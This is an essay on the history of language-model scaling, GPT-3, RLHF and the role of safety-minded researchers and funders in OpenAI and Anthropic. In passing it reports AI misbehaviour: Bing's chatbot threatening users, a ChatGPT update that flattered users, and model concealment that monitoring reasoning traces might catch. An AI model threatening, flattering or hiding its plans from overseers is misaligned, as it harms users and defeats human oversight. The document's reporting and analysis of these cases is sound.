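*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) measured how much language models improve as they get larger. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Dario Amodei guided it. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and compared their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next word.

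The loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the amount of computation. For computation, if neither of the others is holding the model back, the formula is

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation spent on training and *C*₀ is a constant. Multiplying *C* by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3 would drop to about 2.67, which means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next word rises from about 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

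*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that with such a small exponent, huge increases in computation can produce only modest reductions in loss. But those reductions were predictable, because the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of computation and details such as the network's depth or width hardly affected it. A company could train a few cheap models and estimate how well an expensive one would perform before paying for it.

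Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a given amount of computation, *C*, between model size and training text. As *C* grows, the number of parameters should grow as *C*^0.73 and the amount of text only as *C*^0.27. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and trained on about 1.9 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this advice.

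In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, a rival lab, used the method from Kaplan's group and corrected its advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training computation. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported curves similar to those of Kaplan's group in 2017, but Kaplan's group did more than anyone before it to turn them into a plan for building large language models, and it published the plan.

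### GPT-3

OpenAI followed the plan immediately. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all of its parameters at once. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2.

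GPT-3's developers wanted to know whether a much larger model would be better at picking up a task from its prompt. After being shown a few questions with answers, GPT-3 could often answer a new question in the same manner without further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score was the highest at the time for any model that answered without looking things up, including models trained specifically for such questions.

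"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, lists what each author contributed. Amodei designed and led the research. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving and used the scaling laws to guide its design. Tom Brown helped build the training system and run the experiments in training the models on text, and Jack Clark led the analysis of ethical effects. All five later co-founded Anthropic. The paper also credits Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in a prompt, and Sutskever with advocating scaling early.

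The reasons for going so fast are harder to document. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as quickly as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would gain a lead over its competitors. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps, but Amodei prevailed and got a new Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips. Despite his preference for delaying release, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

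According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Researchers at Meta asked their managers for similar resources but were largely ignored. At Google, the head of research, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train a single giant model, but executives agreed only two years later, after ChatGPT frightened them. The safety-minded researchers' work thus convinced other researchers well before it convinced the people who controlled the budgets.

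### From GPT-3 to an assistant

GPT-3 continued text well but did not reliably do what people asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to the model, using written answers instead of video clips. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to produce answers that scored well.

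At this last step the training subtracts a penalty, β ln(*p*/*p*₀), from each answer's score. Here *p* is the probability the adjusted model assigns to its answer, *p*₀ is the probability the model assigned to that answer before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start giving answers unlike any the contractors had ranked, which the reward model might score highly by mistake.

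The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the retrained one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt to help it. When the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, the retrained models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

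The contractors were judging helpfulness on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, so their preference doesn't mean that the small model knew more than the large one. It does show that OpenAI could make GPT-3 more useful with relatively little computation. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.

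OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. By then DeepMind and Anthropic had also trained chatbots with RLHF. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for the chat version of Llama 2, which it released in 2023.

### Ellen's charge against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, used this history to accuse Anthropic's founders of being "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. Ellen argued that they scaled up GPT as fast as they could, then published papers that showed competitors how to do the same. In Ellen's view, someone who wants more time to work on safety has no reason to do either, so they were acting as capabilities researchers, whatever they called themselves. Ellen contrasts them with Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on whether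 language models were getting too big.

Ellen admits that the essay is not a balanced analysis and that Radford, Sutskever and Altman also pushed the work forward. But its most important claims about the papers are right. Dario Amodei did lead the research on GPT-3. Ellen is also right that a majority of Anthropic's founders worked on the scaling-laws paper. Daniela Amodei recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* that the company began with seven people from OpenAI, and four of them (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) were among the paper's ten authors.

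Ellen also writes that the group increased data 100-fold, parameters 1,000-fold and computation 10,000-fold in three years. From the first GPT to GPT-3, parameters rose about 1,500-fold and the amount of text roughly 100-fold. Computation rose a little under 4,000-fold by OpenAI's figures, so Ellen's figure for computation is too high. The increases took less than two years, rather than three.

Two of Ellen's claims need more serious correction. One is that Christiano invented RLHF. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already tried the basic approach, and that their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. DeepMind's researchers share the credit or blame for RLHF. Ellen also quotes only the opening of the paper, about training useful agents cheaply, and omits the passage on misaligned objectives soon after it.

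Other companies were also massively scaling up language models on text of dubious origin before Amodei and his collaborators built GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues lists earlier models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters respectively. Google had trained its model on about 750 gigabytes of web text, more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. The evidence does support the claim that nobody else had tried a tenfold jump in size, but it doesn't show whether someone else would soon have done so.

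A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The researcher said they had written down conditions under which they would quit, and would have left and spoken out years ago if they agreed with Ellen. Their account deserves some weight because they know things about Anthropic that outsiders don't. But the reply was short, for lack of time, and identified no specific error in what Ellen wrote about OpenAI. Ellen's case is weakest on motives, because the papers show what people did but usually not why, and it relies heavily on Hao's interviews for the rest.

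### How much difference RLHF made

In early 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He thinks the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a model does and training it on those judgments. RLHF is the most basic version, and researchers had to get it working before they could study its failures or try anything more ambitious. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even this was impractical.

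Christiano made what he called wild guesses about the harm he had done by accelerating AI. He estimated that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the 100 people who accelerated it most, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought his effect was small because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and other people would have developed RLHF before long. He also thought that if he had held back, later progress would have been faster, partly making up for the delay.

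Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. He also thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT became popular because it was a free assistant that anyone could talk to, and that the underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3.

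Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted some users. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without it was not commercially viable. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly. The results people usually cite from Ouyang and colleagues compare the original GPT-3 with models retrained on both written examples and rankings, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF and can't settle the question either.

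Christiano's concession about language models matters more than the estimates. He said that the big argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train these models, and that RLHF was not the main problem. This is close to Ellen's complaint, and Brown and colleagues thank him for early discussions of scaling.

### What other people contributed

Many of the essential contributions came from people who were not working on safety. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the neural network design behind every GPT model. It processes all the words of a passage in parallel, which suits Nvidia's chips. Radford showed that a transformer trained only to predict text also learned other skills. Sutskever is harder to classify because he had discussed the dangers of AI with Musk by 2016. He had helped to show in 2012 that large neural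 networks trained on graphics chips could far outperform other methods at recognising images, and he argued for scaling long before it was popular.

The chips were as necessary as the ideas. One of the Nvidia processors that OpenAI used would have needed about 355 years to train GPT-3, assuming it could sustain 28 trillion operations a second.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. They found that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is faster than chips improved. But they also found that growth in computation had contributed more to the models' progress than better algorithms had.

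Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues (2025) questioned how neatly the effects of better algorithms and more computation can be separated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they began with an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main improvements on small models and added estimates for the others, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with the amount of computation. The transformer was therefore worth far more to a company willing to spend heavily on computation.

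If this is right, Google's researchers deserve credit for the largest single improvement in algorithms. But the studies understate what safety-minded researchers contributed. They measure how well models predict text, which RLHF is not meant to improve. They also count computation without crediting the people who persuaded companies to pay for it. The scaling laws and GPT-3 were a large part of the case for that spending, so Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues deserve credit for some of the progress attributed to computation.

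### Work that makes a model both safer and more useful

Ouyang and colleagues recommended their method of retraining models to follow instructions as a form of alignment research, and reported that it made models more helpful to users than a 100-fold increase in size did. A model that follows instructions is closer to what its makers intend, and customers will pay more for it. It also follows harmful instructions better. When the researchers told the retrained models to be as biased as possible, the models produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

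Christiano would judge such research by whether it helps with an important way AI might fail, while Ellen asks whether it gives competitors something they can use. RLHF does both, so they can agree on nearly all the facts and still classify it differently.

The effect on safety is also hard to measure separately. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities and found that more capable models did better on many of the tests. These included TruthfulQA, on which Ouyang's team had reported progress. A lab could therefore report improved safety just by training a larger model.

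The boundary became harder to draw in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on an automatic check of its final answers. Its accuracy on problems from a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The procedure resembles the last step of RLHF, with an answer checker in place of the reward model, and it has nothing to do with safety. Reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, but the labs first learned to use it on large language models through RLHF.

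In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT a few days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a reward based on human feedback, in the form of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Capabilities research can also help safety by accident. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from rival labs, pointed out that reasoning models write out their working in words, so people can read it and sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity could disappear if developers changed how they trained the models. Such monitoring could help against the kind of concealment that Anthropic disclosed to investors in 2026.

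## What safety-minded funders paid for

Before the big technology companies were willing to fund this kind of research, some of the money came from people who thought AI might kill everyone. They invested in DeepMind, gave OpenAI $30 million and supplied most of Anthropic's first $700 million. These sums are tiny compared with what Microsoft, Amazon and Google have spent since, so the dispute is largely about whether the early money had a larger effect than its size suggests.

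### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists the same amount and terms on its website.

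OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the larger deal because it wanted influence, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group working only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and policy analysis.

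Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. It did not discuss whether its $30 million grant to OpenAI might speed up AI. The omission is surprising because Karnofsky was present in 2013 when Dario Amodei said that even well-meant work could speed up AI.

The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. Donors gave the nonprofit about $130 million in all, by OpenAI's count, so Open Philanthropy supplied about 23% of that. One year's instalment would have covered a third of the roughly $30 million OpenAI spent in 2017. After Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed four directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky.

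Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI didn't need the money and was really getting approval from a funder known for worrying about AI. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The first claim is too strong, since a third of a year's budget is a substantial sum. The second is more plausible. Moskovitz later recalled that Altman had simply invited them to join in, and had not been selling a board seat to close a deal.

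Moskovitz also thought OpenAI was virtually certain to have started without the grant. He was right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it got the grant. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit company before 2019.

A sceptic in the same online discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. With 100 draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 130 draws, about what OpenAI's donors paid for, it is 73%. On those odds, the grant made a real difference. Moskovitz, who had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, answered that investors there had invested on the strength of a good story and smaller milestones, so a lab could survive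 without a spectacular result. He had seen such funding rounds from the inside, but one lab is limited evidence about how others raise money.

### The first money for DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind. Thiel reportedly supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. Google bought out all the early investors when it acquired DeepMind. It later spent far more on the company than they had, and in 2019 alone it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

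Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but had concluded that "Plan A failed". An investor who only replaces a careless one adds no capital to the industry, but he helps only if the company listens to him more than it would have to the other investor.

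Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that early in 2021 Dario Amodei asked Tallinn and others for money to start Anthropic, and that his stake in the company has since made Tallinn a billionaire. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists the other investors as Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The round valued the company at about $1 billion, so the investors together bought roughly 12% of it.

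Moskovitz also became a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. He said in a statement to the *New York Times* that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). A LessWrong participant reported that Moskovitz sincerely believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. Some Anthropic employees told the same person that this had been a priority for a time but never a commitment. If both accounts are right, Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first backers, thought he was funding a company committed to restraint when it had made no such commitment.

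Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors, invested a year later. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, according to the investment database PipeSeed, and FTX put in $500 million of that for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had bought the shares with customers' money. The bankruptcy administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to repaying creditors rather than to AI safety.

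| Money | Share of the company's funding at the time | Beside later money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017: $30 million | About 23% of all donations to the nonprofit | 0.2% of the $13 billion Microsoft had committed by 2023 |
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others to Anthropic, 2021: $124 million | All of the first round | 0.1% of the $107.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed |
| FTX to Anthropic, 2022: $500 million | 86% of the second round and 71% of both together | 0.5% of the same $107.3 billion |

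The listing figure comes from *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) and includes $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately to Google, Nvidia and other companies.

Open Philanthropy has no stake in OpenAI because the money it gave was a gift. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is worth billions, but even $5 billion would be less than half of 1% of the company at the listing price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculates from the prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% after putting in about $18 billion, and Google owns 13.4% after putting in about $33 billion.

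Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes either, but both companies have other ways to apply pressure, which Tallinn and Moskovitz never had. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next decade or so, and 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces.

### Approval and recruits

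In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff partly attribute the safety movement's rise inside leading AI companies to its close relationship with major donors. A donor's name could reassure researchers who worried about AI and wondered whether a lab was a decent place to work. Tallinn accepts that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit such people, though he isn't sure it did.

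The OpenAI grant may have sped up AI by more than its money alone did. In 2023, one defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The defender thought the grant caused only a small part of that, and that the money itself hardly mattered. This is one person's guess, and it is far above the few days for which Christiano blamed himself. But the defender also thought the grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, so the guess wasn't an attempt to make the grant look bad.

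### The OpenAI board dismisses Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. Moskovitz has said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and got the other leaders to think about them, and that it is hard to tell what any one director changed.

On November 17, 2023, Toner and three other directors, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit's board controlled the company and Microsoft had no seat on it.

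After the board fired Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. Employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

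People still disagree about whether the dispute concerned safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can't oversee safety without being able to trust what the chief executive tells them.

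In January 2023, Karnofsky counted the 2017 grant to OpenAI neither among the better grants nor among the worse ones. He thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than whatever company would have existed in its place. That July, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team. Some people took this as proof that the grant had paid off, but OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.

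The board seat gave people worried about AI a say in the most important decision OpenAI's directors made. But the staff could leave for Microsoft, which could supply computers and salaries, so the directors' legal power gave them much less control than it had seemed to in 2017.

Luke Muehlhauser, who took part in the 2013 conversation and later worked at Open Philanthropy, a safety-minded funder, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

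### Tallinn's defence

In 2025 Tallinn answered Ellen's criticism of Anthropic's early backers. He said people often asked why he invested in AI if it worried him. His policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gave three reasons for it.

His first reason for investing is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. His second reason is that he gives away more when he is richer. His third is that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares do well, so the investment works as a kind of insurance.

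He called the criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, which holds that you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. A hundred safety-minded investors following the same policy might make a difference even if one may not. He had hesitated at the time because investing risked signalling approval, and he had discussed this with Yudkowsky. But he didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

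Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money. Its founders had just built GPT-3, and other companies started by former OpenAI staff raised venture capital. But he also said that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a large part in their early strategy. If so, his money gave them time without much pressure to sell products, which ordinary investors would not have given them. Anthropic released no chatbot to the public until March 2023. That freedom may have made the company more careful, which would count in Tallinn's favour, but he can't claim credit for it and also say that his investment changed nothing.

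### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. Dai had read a private document by Amodei, "The Big Blob of Compute", and doubted that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He also didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea. Anthropic had invited several people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement.

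He considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he remembers it, people like him would have invested through a separate company whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI. He understood that startups often arrange investments this way. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour.

Tallinn had cited Dai's refusal as an example of applying functional decision theory. Dai corrected him, saying he had relied mostly on common-sense ethics. Dai doubts that one person's choice is tied closely enough to other people's for the theory to change much.

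Someone replied to Dai that his money was too small to matter, so he could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing the company. Another participant doubted that this would work, because early investors make much more difference than later ones and a company may shut a critical investor out of its next round. Dai had waited until 2023 to mention his refusal to invest in public, because he thought it would be bad manners to discuss views he knew from a private document. His refusal therefore withheld an endorsement but didn't warn anyone else while the round was open.

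### When investing to donate comes out ahead

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a lab, the shares grow a hundredfold, and the investor gives half of the $1 billion to safety work. If the lab could have raised 90% of the investment elsewhere, it has only $1 million more than it would have had, while safety work gains $500 million. Investing and then donating does more good than harm unless an extra dollar for the lab does over 500 times as much harm as a donated dollar does good.

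This is close to Tallinn's picture and strongly favors the policy, but it omits the value of the investor's endorsement. If the investor's name also brings the lab recruits and credibility worth $99 million, the lab gains $100 million in all, and the ratio falls from 500 to 5. If the investor then gives away a tenth of the proceeds instead of half, it falls to 1. If only a fifth of those donations reach useful work in time, it falls to 0.2, and the policy does net harm if a dollar to the lab does more than a fifth as much harm as a dollar of useful safety work does good.

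In general, the policy comes out ahead when

*D* × *b* > (*M* + *E*) × *h*

where *D* is the amount donated, *M* is the money the lab would not otherwise have raised, *E* is the value of the endorsement to the lab, *b* is the good that each donated dollar does and *h* is the harm that each extra dollar for the lab does. Tallinn's claim that founders can raise money easily only makes *M* small. His critics are mostly worried about *E*, which nobody has measured.

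A high return doesn't settle the matter either, because *E* may rise along with *D*. If an endorsement helped a lab attract its first good researchers, the endorsement's value grows with the company. The investment should also be compared with what else the investor could have bought. Nvidia's shares, for example, rose more than tenfold between mid-2021 and late 2025. Buying them on the stock market would have raised less for safety than investing in Anthropic did, but without vouching for a new lab.

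Dai's strongest objection is that *b* may be negative, in which case a larger fortune does more damage. He doesn't regret missing the profit, because he finds it hard to identify people who would do more good than harm with it. He gives Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse, and says he often regretted his own past attempts to direct resources to others. Tallinn also worries about doing harm, and says his grant advisers keep returning to whether a given project helps or hurts.

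Even good donations may come too late. In 2025 Tallinn said his fund had not made every grant its evaluators wanted, partly for lack of ready cash. Much larger sums are now expected. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Safety groups will find it harder to use an extra million dollars well when so many other donors have just become rich from Anthropic shares.

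In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He called for companies to stop training new models, though they could go on using the ones they have.

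## Whether language models would have arrived without them

Tallinn defended his stake in Anthropic partly by saying that other investors would have put up the money. People who built the models often say something similar about the technology itself. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Spelled out, the replaceability argument runs like this:

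1. If safety-minded people had stayed out of AI, other people would have built large language models anyway.
2. Those other people would have done it almost as soon.
3. Getting the technology slightly sooner does little harm.
4. People deserve blame only for the difference they make.

If all four premises are true, the safety-minded people who helped to build language models deserve little blame.

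The more people we imagine removing, the harder it is to believe that others would have developed language models just as quickly. If one researcher had stayed away, colleagues would probably have done the same work within weeks. If the whole GPT-3 team had stayed away, a rival lab would have had to take the lead. If everyone who worried about AI after 2000 had stayed out of the field, DeepMind would have lacked an early investor and OpenAI might never have started.

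### Who else could have built GPT-3

Google was the obvious candidate. Its researchers had led the work on the transformer, and it designed its own AI chips and owned enormous data centres. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, it described a chatbot named Meena. The figures in Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) imply that Google used about a third as much computation to train Meena as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, although Meena was a much smaller network.

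DeepMind was also close behind, producing Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that the team had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The team wanted large models for alignment research. A researcher at OpenAI can therefore fairly say that DeepMind would have done the work instead, but Gopher is poor evidence that language models would have arrived without safety-minded people, because safety-minded people helped build it.

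The cost of training would not have held other companies back for long. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates that the computation for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. Two years after GPT-3, Meta trained a copy, OPT-175B, for about $1.7 million. A good part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times as efficient. Meta also had OpenAI's paper to work from and free software that other companies had released.

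Labs outside the United States quickly followed OpenAI. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel had built models on GPT-3's scale by the summer of 2021, and Inspur and Baidu in China both built one that year. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu released a model that was probably better than GPT-3. All of these came after OpenAI had published its results, so they show that plenty of organisations could follow, but not whether any of them would have gone first. Karen Hao argues that Chinese companies would not have gone first.

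According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scaling were so predictable. This weakens the replaceability argument, because OpenAI provided that insight by publishing the scaling laws and GPT-3. But Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI hadn't published, another organisation would have discovered either the scaling laws or GPT-3's abilities about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

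People at OpenAI seem to have thought that rivals were close behind. The company held back the GPT-3 paper for some months, and a senior member later described "white-knuckling it" during the wait, since it would have been a setback if someone else had published first. Researchers in every field fear this, often wrongly, so the recollection is better evidence of the mood at OpenAI than of how close anyone else was.

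### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google was much slower to release language models than to build them. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Fox Business, describes how the engineer Daniel De Freitas and colleagues asked to release Meena in at least a limited form. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. Executives still would not allow a public demonstration because they worried about Google's reputation and the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue.

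Google co-founder Sergey Brin now thinks the company was wrong to hold back on language models. He said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that it had underinvested after the transformer paper and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". However, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who worked at Google during those years, claims in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that Google nearly launched its chatbot before OpenAI did.

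The best evidence that the commercial race would have started later without OpenAI is that Google had a working chatbot for more than two years and kept it from the public. Google's executives worried mostly about embarrassment and bias rather than extinction, but they showed more restraint than OpenAI, whose founders had set out to protect humanity from AI.

It is hard to say how much later language models would have arrived without them, because frustrated engineers can leave and build elsewhere. De Freitas and Shazeer, neither of whom was known for warning about AI, quit Google in late 2021 and started a company, Character. It opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and attracted many users but did not cause panic at Google or Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever had earlier left Google for OpenAI. If OpenAI had not existed, he might well have stayed and argued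 for scaling at a company with far more computers.

### Guesses about the speed-up

Cottier tried to work out how far ahead of schedule GPT-3 was. He first extended the trend in how much computation AI developers were using for a typical model, which suggested that a model of GPT-3's size was due in June 2022, 25 months after it actually appeared. But the largest models are always well above the average. Allowing for that, by looking at a chart, he got a date only two months after GPT-3. Finally, a researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. He gave these three estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

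0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier's estimate is less precise than it looks, because half its weight comes from reading a chart by eye and a fifth from what he calls an off-hand comment. If he had used only the chart, he would have concluded that GPT-3 was barely early. He also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months, and said he was very uncertain.

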